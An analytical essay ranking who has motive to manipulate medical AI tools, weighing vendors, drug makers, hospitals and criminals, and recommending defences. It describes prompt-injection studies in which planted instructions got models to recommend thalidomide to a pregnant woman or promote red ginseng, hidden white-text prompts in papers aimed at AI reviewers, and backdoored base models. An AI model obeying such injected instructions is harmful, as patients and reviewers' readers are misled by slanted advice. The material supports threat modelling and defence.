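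People who misuse or resell opioids would have good reason to manipulate an AI that renews prescriptions, but they would gain little from the Utah programme. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the programme covers 192 drugs and that doctors review the first 250 patients. Doctronic says its software can only renew an existing prescription, can't change the dose and never handles controlled drugs such as OxyContin. The software also checks the state's prescription records. "I don't know that there's a large black market for statins," Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News in *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026).

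This defence rests on the company's own description, since Mindgard didn't test the Utah version. It also depends on which drugs the tool can renew, because one that renewed expensive weight-loss injections would be a better target. Elsewhere in the country, a doctor has to approve each prescription, but Axios notes that a manipulated conversation could distort the medical summaries the chatbot writes. A busy doctor might rely on such a summary.

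Chang and colleagues suggest that patients might misreport symptoms to a diagnostic tool to get a sick note and a few days off, as they already can to a doctor. Software makes it easier to try again, because a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations can't compare versions of a story, whereas a doctor would probably notice by the third. But a patient may not need to fool a medical tool at all, since Yadav and Yadav found that general chatbots will often edit a doctor's note on request.

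Patients might lie to an insurer to look ill when they claim disability benefits, or to look healthy when they apply for life insurance. Years of benefits could be worth far more than a sick note, so insurers have reason to ask for records and tests as well as the applicant's own account. There seems to be no public case of a patient making money by deceiving a medical AI tool, but an insurer might record such a case only as a false statement.

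### Instructions slipped into a patient's question

A third party could also change what a patient asks. Lee and colleagues tested this in the trial that reported a 94.4 percent success rate. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each three times on three small commercial models, with and without planted instructions. Without the instructions, the models made the unwanted recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations. When asked a follow-up question, the models still made it in 75 of the 108 manipulated conversations.

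The researchers then tried to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. They made five attempts on each model and succeeded in all five with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The samples were tiny and newer models have replaced all three, but the results suggest that using a larger model gave little protection.

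The trial assumed that the attacker could alter the patient's message before it reached the model. In the test of larger models, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension might contain. A thief with that much access could probably steal passwords and card numbers, which are much easier to turn into money than bad medical advice.

It is hard to see who would profit from giving thalidomide to a pregnant woman, but five of the scenarios promoted red ginseng, a herbal product whose sellers would gain from a recommendation. Those attacks succeeded in all 45 attempts, and the advice persisted in 41. The ginseng scenarios therefore deserve more attention in a threat model based on money, even though most of them are less dangerous. A seller wouldn't have to break into anybody's browser, because it could put a "Summarize with AI" button on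 its website, as the companies Microsoft caught did.

The trial's published rate of 91.7 percent for the most dangerous scenarios appears to be a mix-up. The number of scenarios in each group implies that the correct rate is 93.3 percent, and that 91.7 percent is the rate for the next most dangerous group.

### Why older crimes pay criminals better

Criminals already make money from hospitals with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Chang and colleagues write that attackers get in through known weaknesses in image-storage systems and through old versions of Windows that many hospitals still use. They also cite malware that prevented Illinois hospitals from submitting claims to Medicaid. A hospital that can't submit claims loses income every day, which puts it under pressure to pay.

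Billing fraud needs even less technical skill. Chang and colleagues cite a Justice Department announcement that 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, had been charged over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses, an average of $8.3 million per defendant. The charges are only allegations, and the defendants may not have kept all the money.

The table compares these crimes with an outsider's attack on a hospital's model. The entries are an interpretation based on how each crime works.

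| | Ransomware | Billing for care nobody received | Manipulating a hospital's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the criminal | The hospital | The insurer | Nobody, unless a partner profits from the wrong answers |
| What the criminal needs | A way into the network | A provider's billing identity and patients' details | Access to the model or its data, and some knowledge of how it works |
| When the money arrives | Soon after the attack, if the hospital gives in | When the insurer pays the claims | Only after the answers change and somebody acts on them |
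| What happens if the victim notices | The criminal can demand payment | The payments stop | The hospital can replace the model |

Ransomware has an advantage in the last row because the criminal wants the hospital to notice the attack, while someone who manipulates a model has to stay hidden for as long as the scheme runs.

Criminals who bill for care that never took place have a reason to manipulate one kind of model, the software insurers use to review claims. Like hospitals, they write the claims this software checks, so they can make false ones resemble those it normally approves.

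Extortion is another possibility, though a hypothetical one. A gang could claim to have poisoned a hospital's diagnostic software and demand money to reveal how. Hospitals find it so hard to prove that a model is clean that the gang might not have to poison anything. It would still need convincing evidence, and a hospital that could switch to another product would have little reason to pay.

### Rivals, saboteurs and hostile states

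A software company might want to make a rival's model look unreliable, but it would share the benefit with every other competitor and bear the risk of prosecution alone. Chang and colleagues also mention stealing the rival's model, which seems more worthwhile for a company willing to break the law, because the thief keeps what it steals.

The break-even formula is of little use for analysing saboteurs and hostile governments, because they want to do harm and don't need to turn a wrong diagnosis into money. Courts may also be unable to punish a foreign government. Such a government could plant a backdoor in a base model and leave it unused until a crisis, which would make no sense for a company that has to earn back its costs.

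Abtahi and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on a supplier whose model serves 50 to 200 institutions. They cite SolarWinds as a precedent, where attackers tampered with a software company's product and reached thousands of its customers. The SolarWinds attack involved ordinary software, so it is evidence that governments can compromise a supplier, but not that anyone has poisoned a medical model.

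An employee with a grudge has much more limited means, but the pneumonia scenario makes most sense for this kind of attacker. The technician already has access and doesn't need anyone to pay for the missed cases. Even so, deleting files or altering patients' records would do damage sooner and wouldn't depend on how the model's next round of training turned out.

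## Ranking the adversaries and checking the ranking against known cases

To compare the parties described so far, an assessor has to score them against the same tools. This example uses an invented American hospital with 10,000 Medicare admissions a year. The hospital uses an AI scribe, a coding tool that suggests extra diagnoses, and a free, ad-funded tool that answers drug questions. The table scores eight parties, each on the method it would most likely choose. Scores run from 0 to 3, and a higher score always means more reason to worry, so a party likely to be caught quickly scores low on escaping detection. The scores are judgements based on the cases in the preceding sections.

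| Party and likely method | Documented motive | Money at stake | Access already held | Cost against existing means | Deniability | Escaping detection | Harm to patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor favours a sponsor's drug | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Drug maker publishes one-sided articles | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Hospital managers slant the coding tool | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
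| Clinician dictates false findings | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Patient lies during a recorded visit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Employee with a grudge enters false data | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Insurer tampers with the coding tool | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Criminal gang breaks in and alters a model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

### Reasons for the scores

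A party scores 3 for documented motive if a court has found, or somebody has admitted, that this kind of party distorted medical decisions for money. Practice Fusion admitted doing so, Purdue pleaded guilty to conspiring to pay Practice Fusion for it, and a court sent a Florida dermatologist to prison over needless procedures. Hospitals and insurers score 2 because most of the cases against them ended in settlements or are still in court. Patients score 1 because the evidence on them comes mainly from tests of chatbots. Gangs and angry employees also score 1 because nobody has recorded either manipulating a medical model.

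Money at stake is what one scheme could bring in, at this hospital or anywhere else it works. More than $500,000 scores 3. The hospital would gain about $685,000 a year in the earlier example, Practice Fusion's deal was worth $959,700, and its staff projected at least $8.5 million for Purdue. The drug maker also scores 3, but this assumes a similar gain, because nobody has measured what one-sided articles earn through AI tools. Between $5,000 and $500,000 scores 2. One scribe company advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician. An insurer covering a fifth of the hospital's Medicare patients would save about $137,000 if the tool missed as many complications as it adds in the example. A patient scores 1 for gaining a prescription or a few days off. A gang also scores 1 because it earns nothing from wrong answers unless it can extort money, and the employee isn't after money at all.

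Whoever controls a tool's settings gets 3 for access. The hospital controls the coding tool, and the vendor controls whatever runs on its own servers. Clinicians, patients and employees get 2 because they supply what the tools read or hear. The drug maker can only publish articles and hope that the drug-question tool retrieves them, and the insurer would need an accomplice, so both get 1. The gang has no access unless it breaks in.

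The cost column compares manipulating the tool with the party's usual way of getting the same result, and a 3 means manipulating the tool takes less money or effort. Changing a setting costs the hospital less than coaching hundreds of doctors, the vendor only has to add a line of instructions, and the drug maker pays for its articles anyway. Clinicians and patients get a 2 because lying to a scribe takes them about as much effort as lying without one. An employee could do damage sooner by deleting files. The insurer and the gang both get a 0 because the insurer can refuse claims with its own software and the gang can use ransomware.

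The hospital, the drug maker and the patient each score 3 for deniability. The hospital can say that it wants complete records, the drug maker's articles may be accurate, and nobody can disprove a patient's pain. The vendor's answers may look defensible, but the sponsor's payment leaves a contract as evidence. A clinician can claim to have misremembered, and an employee's false entry can look like a mistake. The insurer would struggle to explain any dealings with the hospital's software, and a break-in has no innocent explanation.

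The drug maker is the most likely to escape detection, since its articles are public and probably lawful. Practice Fusion's alert ran for almost three years, but the emails about it survived. Auditors can ask for the hospital's charts and compare its codes with them, and a doctor sometimes notices that a patient is being deceptive. The hospital probably has no clean copy to compare with a model that a gang or an employee has corrupted, though its logs may show the intrusion or the edits. All of these get 2. Clinicians get 1 because a recording or the patient could contradict the note. An insurer also gets 1, because the hospital would notice the missing revenue and look for the cause.

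Harm is greatest where a manipulated tool could kill, through opioids, missed diagnoses or wrong doses. One-sided articles and false findings lead to worse or needless treatment, so they score 2 for harm. Manipulation by the hospital, the patient or the insurer would mostly lead to wrong payments or small benefits, and to a chart that could mislead the next doctor.

### Changing the weights

Weighting every column equally is hard to justify, since a fraud investigator cares most about money and a patient-safety officer cares most about harm. The next table ranks the parties under five sets of weights. An equals sign marks a tie.

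| Party | All equal | Motive and money doubled | Access tripled | Harm tripled | Motive and money left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug maker | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2= |
| Hospital managers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2= |
| Clinician | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Patient | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4= |
| Employee with a grudge | 6 | 6= | 6 | 5 | 4= |
| Insurer | 7 | 6= | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Criminal gang | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

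The vendor, the drug maker and the hospital's managers take the top three places in every version of the ranking, even when motive and money are left out of the scoring. Their order is much less certain because only a point or two separates them, and a reader who disagrees with a couple of scores could put any of them first. The adversaries in the middle change places, while the insurer and the gang stay near the bottom.

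Adding the scores lets a party with no access make up for it by being very dangerous. Multiplying them prevents this, leaving the top five in the same order and giving the insurer and the gang a score of zero. But the employee with a grudge also scores zero, because money isn't the motive, so multiplication suits only a list of adversaries who want money.

The top three stay the same until harm is weighted more than four times as heavily as each of the other columns. Above that weight, the employee and the clinician both rank above the hospital's managers. An assessor who weights harm that heavily can rely on the vendor's position but on very little else in the table.

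The insurer's low ranking applies only to these three tools. If the same insurer slanted its own claim-review program, it would control the settings, have a ready excuse and need no accomplice. It could also gain far more, and patients could go without care. Its total would rise from 8 to about 18.

### Health workers' answers and researchers' priorities

Chang and colleagues asked 106 American health workers to rate how feasible it would be for various people to gain certain kinds of access, from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible). The table gives the average ratings for the three kinds of access that matter most here.

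| Who | Alter training data | Reach the model itself | Alter what the tool receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminal | 5.14 | 4.94 | 5.18 |
| Cloud provider that runs the model | 4.92 | 4.69 | 4.53 |
| Health worker | 4.78 | 3.25 | 4.58 |
| Outside organisation, such as an insurer | 4.16 | 3.59 | 4.01 |
| Researcher | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.34 |
| Rival company | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Patient | 2.19 | 1.96 | 2.40 |

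Criminals come first in the survey but last or second to last in most of the rankings above. The results are compatible because the survey asked what each party could do, while the scoring table also accounts for whether it would be worth the effort. The survey also asked what people could do "on their own", which excludes the arrangement with the best evidence, in which a drug maker pays a vendor.

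When asked separately how realistic certain scenarios were, respondents found several plausible, including insurers manipulating AI predictions, rivals sabotaging one another and criminals spreading malware, so they don't think only of outsiders. But the scenario about cloud providers concerned snooping on patients' data, and no scenario had a hospital slanting its own coding tool or a vendor selling a recommendation, so respondents couldn't rate those two threats.

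The low figure for patients is odd in a hospital that uses an AI scribe, because the scribe's input includes what the patient says. Respondents may have been thinking of stored records, which patients can rarely change. Even if we accept their view and give the gang 3 for access and the patient 0, each scores 10 points, well below the clinician's 14.

The sample also limits what the averages can show. Chang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online survey panel. Of the respondents, 12.3 percent were doctors, about a quarter were nurses, and only one was a healthcare IT administrator. These respondents know a good deal about who handles a patient's record, but their ratings of who could access a model's parameters are mostly impressions.

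Security researchers have different priorities again. Of Chang and colleagues' 109 papers, 39 percent studied altered inputs, about 36 percent concerned diagnosis from images (the groups overlap), and only about 2 percent concerned predicting a patient's risk of disease. Their catalogue of attacks has only two entries for automated coding, the tool that affects this hospital's income most directly. One used typing errors to make a coding model less accurate, which wouldn't necessarily raise anyone's bills, and the other concerned privacy.

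About 64 percent of the health workers had come across AI in the features of electronic records and 47 percent in administrative work, while relatively few mentioned imaging. Researchers have practical reasons to prefer images, since public collections exist and experimenters can measure exactly how much an image has changed. Chang and colleagues added to the imbalance by including only papers that tested an attack or a defence on health data, which excluded legal and economic studies of operators steering their own tools. The review's counts are therefore a poor guide to what will happen, although they show well what researchers test.

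People who discuss medical AI online worry more about human oversight and safety than about security vulnerabilities. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,514 discussions from 14 medical forums on Reddit into six themes. Human oversight accounted for 31.6 percent, safety for almost 30 percent and security vulnerabilities for about 7 percent. None of the themes was about who profits from an answer, so these figures can't show how often people raised that question.

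### Authors who hid instructions from reviewers

The scores are based on the assumption that people with ordinary access and something to gain will use cheap, deniable methods before they try anything technical. Academic publishing offers a test of this assumption, because authors want good reviews and some reviewers now have a language model write them.

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden prompts in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The prompts were in white or microscopic text, which a person would miss but a model would read. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, and three contained a detailed outline of the review, including the trivial weaknesses it should mention.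 Nature also counted 18, with authors from 44 institutions, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Lin calls his figure a lower bound, because an author could submit the doctored version to a journal and post a clean one on arXiv. The same searches found no such manuscripts on medRxiv, the equivalent site for medicine.

Much of this fits the prediction. The authors had an interest in the result, they already controlled the document, and the method took one line of text. Many used identical wording, which suggests they copied it from one another. One author told the Blog of the APA (*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, 2025) that the idea came from a post on X. This author had previously had a paper rejected after what looked like a machine-written review, and compared the hidden prompt to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it.

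The excuse that these prompts were traps is weak. As Lin points out, a real trap would tell the model to do something harmless and obvious, such as reviewing a different paper, but these prompts all helped the author. *Publication Ethics*, the rules of the leading machine-learning conference ICML, treats the practice as misconduct and compares it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. In 2025 ICML found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted, but did not withdraw the acceptances because the conference was about a week away.

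The prediction is therefore least accurate on deniability. Hidden text looks bad as soon as anyone finds it, but authors used it anyway, presumably because they thought nobody would look. People may care more about cost and the chance of detection than about having a good excuse. Removing deniability from the scoring table doesn't change the order of the top four.

The authors also had a better method available. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models choose the best paper from a small set in which the others were only slightly worse. The researchers then added either a command or a false claim of prestige, such as an MIT affiliation, to one of the weaker papers.

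| Model | Change in correct choices after a command | After a claim of prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.5 points | −32.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −14 points | −38 points |
| GPT-4o | −6 points | −10 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +4 points | −17 points |

The claim of prestige did more damage than commands in all four models, and an author who really works at MIT could make it truthfully. But when the models chose between job applicants, commands did more damage in three of the four.

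In a further hiring test with GPT-4o, Tang and colleagues widened the gap in quality between the best candidate and the rest. A planted command cut correct choices from 85 to 61.5 percent when the gap was narrow but had no effect when it was wider. If medical tools behave similarly, they are most exposed on questions where two drugs work about equally well. Companies also have the most reason to compete on these questions, and doctors are least likely to notice the manipulation.

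How well a hidden command works depends heavily on the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 conference papers, using a font that showed people harmless words while the software read an instruction. Among the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76 percent and gave 71 percent at least an 8. GPT-5.4 raised its score for 9.5 percent and gave fewer than 2 percent at least an 8. An author rarely knows which model a reviewer will use, but adding a line of white text takes so little effort that it may seem worthwhile anyway.

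### Bond issuers who paid for their ratings

Bond ratings are a closer match for the top of the table. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors rely on their opinions. But since the 1970s, the agencies have earned most of their fees from the companies that issue the bonds.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage bonds could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. The agencies also shared their rating software, so a bank could adjust its mix of loans until the bonds just reached the top grade. Every loan in the mix could be genuine, just as every code can be true when a hospital looks for the combination that pays best.

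Credit rating agencies, like a software vendor, controlled the model and depended on customers who cared about its output. In 2015 Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the Justice Department and a group of states. It didn't admit breaking the law, but acknowledged in an agreed statement of facts that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models. Those decisions required no hacking, and each could pass as professional judgement.

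These two cases make the prediction more plausible, but they don't test it properly because we already knew how both had turned out. A fair test would start with a complete list of scoring systems that people had reasons to cheat, then count how often each method came first. No such list exists, and it would be hard to compile because the most deniable methods leave the fewest records.

Recent scans of the web at least show that cheap manipulation is no longer rare in absolute terms. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 instructions aimed at language models on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. A small number of templates accounted for most of the instructions, which again suggests copying. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found were just as easy to copy.

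### Objections to ranking by motive

Perhaps nobody has recorded a poisoned medical model because nobody can detect one. The force of this objection depends on how many attacks it supposes. If each attack has a chance d of becoming public, the chance that N attacks all stay secret is

(1 − d)^N

If d, the chance that an attack becomes public, is 5 percent, there is about a 36 percent chance that none of 20 attacks would become public, but less than a 1 percent chance for 100 attacks. If d is 1 percent, the chance for 100 attacks is 37 percent. The lack of public cases is therefore decent evidence that such attacks are not common, but almost no evidence that there haven't been a few.

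The record of known cases is somewhat better evidence about companies than about individuals. A drug maker that poisoned a model would need a budget, staff and a sales forecast, while a technician acting alone would need none of them. The Practice Fusion case shows how the documents from a company's planning reach investigators.

A deliberate search can also quickly reveal many unrecorded cases. For its 2026 conference, ICML hid instructions in every submitted paper that told a model to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers as a result, and the organisers think they caught only the most careless reviewers. Anyone relying on recorded cases before the search would have greatly underestimated the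 problem, and the same could be true of steering in hospitals.

Another objection is that one saboteur could do more harm than many profiteers. In an invented example, an employee with a 1 percent chance a year of harming 300 patients causes an expected 3 injuries a year, while a sponsored drug with a 20 percent chance of harming 10 patients causes 2. A scale from 0 to 3 can hide the difference between 10 victims and 300. Ranking by motive helps to predict which manipulations people will try most often, but it is a poor guide to the worst possible outcome, so saboteurs need the separate list described earlier.

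Falling costs could also change the order. If AI made altering a model as easy as using ransomware, the gang's score for cost would rise from 0 to 2, and its total from 7 to 9, but it would still have no obvious buyer for wrong answers. Small sellers with something to promote would probably benefit more. A supplement company can't afford clinical trials or a deal with a large vendor, but it can plant instructions on its own website. The same scoring gives it about 13 points, close to the clinician, because the motive is well documented and the method costs almost nothing, although discovery would be embarrassing. Assessors who use the table should add a row for small sellers if their drug-question tool searches the open web.

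The scores also reflect American payment rules. In a country that gives each hospital a fixed annual budget, an extra diagnosis might bring in no money. The managers' score for money would then fall from 3 to 0 and their total to 14, level with the clinician. The managers and the health authority that funds them would also have a new reason to favour tools that recommend less treatment. Germany and Australia pay hospitals by diagnosis group, so the managers' row would change less there. The vendor and the drug maker would probably stay near the top in most countries, since drug companies compete for prescriptions almost everywhere. How much they could gain depends on how each country sets its prices and on whether doctors or a national purchaser choose the drug.

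## Choosing defences in the order the ranking implies

Most security products, such as passwords, firewalls and filters, protect an honestly run system from outsiders. They do nothing about a vendor that sells the top place in its answers, or a hospital manager who lowers a threshold to raise bills, because both already have the access they need. Likewise, a digital signature on a model can prove that a hospital is running exactly what the vendor released, but the vendor may have slanted the model before releasing it.

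The vendor, the drug maker and the hospital's managers ranked well above the criminal gang, so a hospital that spends its whole budget on conventional security will have little protection against the most likely manipulation. An assessor has to ask who runs each defence as well as whom it stops. The table starts with the measures that protect best against the highest-ranked actors.

| Defence | Whom it mainly stops | Who has to run it | What defeats it |
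|---|---|---|---|
| Payment that doesn't depend on the answer | Vendors, contractors, health plans, hospitals | Whoever pays them | Money from somewhere else, such as a sponsor |
| Disclosure of who funded a tool and wrote its rules | Sponsors that pay vendors | The vendor, under a law or a contract | False entries, and buyers who never look |
| Tamper-evident log of settings | Operators and their staff | The operator, with a copy held elsewhere | Changes made outside the logged system |
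| Independent audit | Anyone whose manipulation changes the answers | An auditor that gains from neither answer | Restricted access, or an auditor anxious for repeat business |
| Penalties and whistleblower rewards | Companies with assets to lose | The government | Lawful conduct, and schemes that few people know about |
| Provenance checks on data and sources | Data suppliers, insiders, sellers with fake studies | Whoever trains or hosts the model | Accurate but one-sided articles |
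| Image hashes | Providers that alter scans | Equipment makers and insurers | Choosing the most persuasive genuine image |
| Filters and robust training | Outsiders and some users | The vendor or operator | Instructions from the operator itself |

The break-even formula helps explain this order. Payment rules reduce the gain, G. Disclosure, logs and audits raise the chance of detection, p, and fines raise the penalty, F. The technical measures at the bottom mostly raise the attacker's cost, C, but that cost stays close to zero for someone who controls the settings.

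### Paying for the work instead of the answer

The best evidence for starting with payment comes from Medicare, where requiring proof of need for ambulance rides to dialysis reduced the rides far more than prosecutions had.

The same approach would suit WISeR, Medicare's prior authorization pilot. In the earlier example, a contractor earned $900 for refusing a $4,000 service and nothing for approving it. If it refuses 16 percent of requests, the final share in Texas, it earns an average of $144 per request. Medicare could spend the same amount without rewarding refusals by paying $144 for every request, whatever the decision. A flat fee would reward the contractor for deciding quickly, so Medicare would still need to check the decisions.

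A hospital can make a similar change in its own contracts by paying for a scribe or coding tool per clinician or per chart, never as a share of extra revenue. This costs very little, but it removes only the vendor's direct motive. The hospital still earns more from a longer list of complications, and vendors know that buyers compare products on revenue. Medicare and private insurers would have to weaken the hospital's motive, for instance by paying more only for complications that needed treatment.

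For Medicare Advantage plans, Medicare could ignore diagnoses that never lead to care. Plans would earn less from doubtful diagnoses, but they would also lose payments for some real conditions that need no care in a given year.

Drug advertising is easier for a hospital to avoid. It can subscribe to a tool that answers drug questions instead of accepting a free one funded by advertising, which makes the supplier less dependent on drug companies. The subscription won't protect doctors from one-sided articles, because a tool without advertising draws on the same journals.

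### Disclosure, and the end of the federal model cards

Since January 2025, American health-records software has had to label its decision tools to keep its federal certification. Developers call these labels model cards. The requirement comes from a rule called HTI-1. In a letter about the plan to repeal it, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) explained that the rule responded to the spread of automated decision tools trained on patients' records.

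For predictive tools such as sepsis alerts, the label has 31 items, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The government's guide to the rule, *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists them all, including the developer, the source of funding for the tool's technical implementation, the criteria for choosing training data, and the schedule for updates. Developers may mark outside validation, the update schedule and some other items as unavailable, but not the funder.

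The funding item also applies to simpler tools based on guidelines, which would probably have included Practice Fusion's pain alert. Under this rule, the company would have had to name Purdue as the funder or lie in a document its customers could read. Lying would not have been difficult, but it would have given investigators further evidence of intent.

The label would miss a drug maker that pays for a finished tool to rank its pill higher in the answers, because that payment doesn't fund the tool's development. The rule also covers only tools that developers supply as part of certified software, so a free website funded by drug advertising needs no label.

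Even this limited protection is about to end. In October 2026 ONC, the office in the US health department that runs the certification programme, completed a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven. One revision removes the model cards and a duty to analyse and reduce the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office.

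ONC says in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that the changes will reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. ONC also argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. When it proposed the repeal, it said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at one.

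That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a purchasing committee that reads a card before rejecting a product leaves no public record of it. Most of the public comments opposed the repeal, and Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters said the real readers are the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Developers had a fairer complaint, that the rule burdened certified records software but not other technology companies' medical tools, though this is a better argument for extending the labels than for abolishing them.

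Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. A hospital worried about sponsors should add two items that the federal list lacks: any payment that depends on what the tool recommends, and the name of anyone outside the vendor who helped write the tool's instructions. A large health system can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard ones, and a doctor who uses a free website has no contract to negotiate.

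### Logs and independent audits

A tamper-evident log records each change to a tool's instructions, thresholds, source rankings and model version, and who requested it. The software gives every entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone rewrites an entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator has to send the latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as a customer or an auditor.

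Such a log costs little to keep because most of the record-keeping is automated. It could show that a vendor added a line about a branded pill on a particular date, though not that the pill's maker had paid for it. An investigator could then look for a contract from around the same time. Nobody seems to have measured whether these logs deter steering.

Certified records software already keeps tamper-resistant logs, but they mainly record who opened or changed a patient's chart. They would help catch an employee who enters false data, but would be little use against a vendor that edits a prompt on its own servers. ONC had also proposed dropping the requirement for these logs. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter, reports that the final rule keeps every privacy and security requirement, so the logging requirement should survive.

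An audit can find a slant in the tool's answers without establishing who caused it or how, although detecting a weak one takes a large sample. The choice of auditor matters because an insurer gains from finding unsupported codes and a billing consultant gains from finding missed ones. A neutral auditor earns the same fee whatever it finds, picks its own sample and keeps the contract even when it reports problems. The credit rating agencies did not meet the last condition. In a hospital, the board should hire the auditor, because the finance department benefits from higher bills.

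Audits also fail when the operator withholds information or when nobody publishes the results. Prosecutors said Practice Fusion withheld information from its court-agreed overseer. Nonalgorithmic notes that Medicare didn't announce the warnings it sent to its WISeR contractors. The public learned of them only through a lawsuit.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

A larger fine has little effect on someone who doesn't expect to be caught. Rewards for whistleblowers make getting caught more likely. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. In the earlier example of a hospital that slants its coding software, triple damages came to $3 million, so the employee who reported it could receive $450,000 to $900,000.

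The effect depends on how many people know. Suppose each of them independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting the scheme, and that a report always leads to the full penalty. If ten people know, the chance of detection is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

That is above the 30 percent at which the scheme in the example stopped being profitable. If only three people know, the chance falls to 14 percent and the scheme is profitable.

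Creating the Practice Fusion alert required salespeople, marketers, programmers and a medical officer, while a vendor could slant a language model with one line of instructions and perhaps two or three people. With fewer people able to report a scheme, whistleblower rewards may be less effective for AI, which is another reason to log changes automatically. Rewards also can't help against lawful conduct, such as publishing one-sided articles.

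### Provenance, image hashes and filters

Provenance checks establish where data came from. For training data, the developer records who supplied each batch and when. For a tool that searches the literature, the operator can restrict the search to known publishers, remove retracted articles and display the funder of every trial it cites. These checks should stop a fake study on a company's website and make it easier to trace a suspicious batch of records to one employee. They won't stop a real trial with a flattering write-up, and neither will the knowledge-graph check, which detects only false claims. Showing the funder at least gives the doctor a reason to be careful.

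Image hashing deals with the altered scans that Finlayson and colleagues imagined in 2018. When the camera or scanner takes a picture, it calculates a hash, signs the hash and sends it to the insurer or a registry. When a provider later submits the image, the insurer recalculates the hash and compares the two. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so the method would catch alterations that no human reviewer could see.

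Hashing is hard to use in practice because hospitals routinely compress images, convert them to other formats or remove patients' names, and each of these also changes the hash. The insurer would need to keep the original file or a signed record of every later step. Finlayson and colleagues thought that verifying images throughout the processing pipeline would be extremely costly, and pointed out that American hospitals had no shared way to authenticate messages or check that nobody had changed them. Providers would also have to buy the new equipment, while insurers would get most of the benefit.

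Hashing also wouldn't stop a dermatologist from submitting the most persuasive of several genuine photographs. It belongs low on the list for now because there is no public case of an altered scan. It would move up if insurers began to approve expensive treatment based only on an image and a model.

Filters look for hidden instructions in documents before a model reads them. Robust training teaches the model to answer manipulated examples correctly. Both can protect an insurer from a provider's doctored file, or a hospital from a stranger's web page. Robust training often makes image models somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can look for alterations that the training didn't include. Neither method works against a slanted system prompt, because the model is supposed to follow its operator's instructions.

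### Gaps in the rules in December 2026

The FDA regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. Congress has exempted much of the software that advises clinicians, provided it doesn't process images or signals and lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, is also lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The vendor makes that judgement first, so a vendor with a sponsor could claim that the sponsor's pill was the only appropriate choice and cite a real article, which the sponsor might have paid for, as the basis.

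According to Nonalgorithmic, repealing the model card requirement will leave the federal nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum for many decision tools inside patient records. A tool that favours one company's drug for every patient doesn't discriminate against anyone. Prosecutors could still use the kickback and false-claims laws, but only after the fact.

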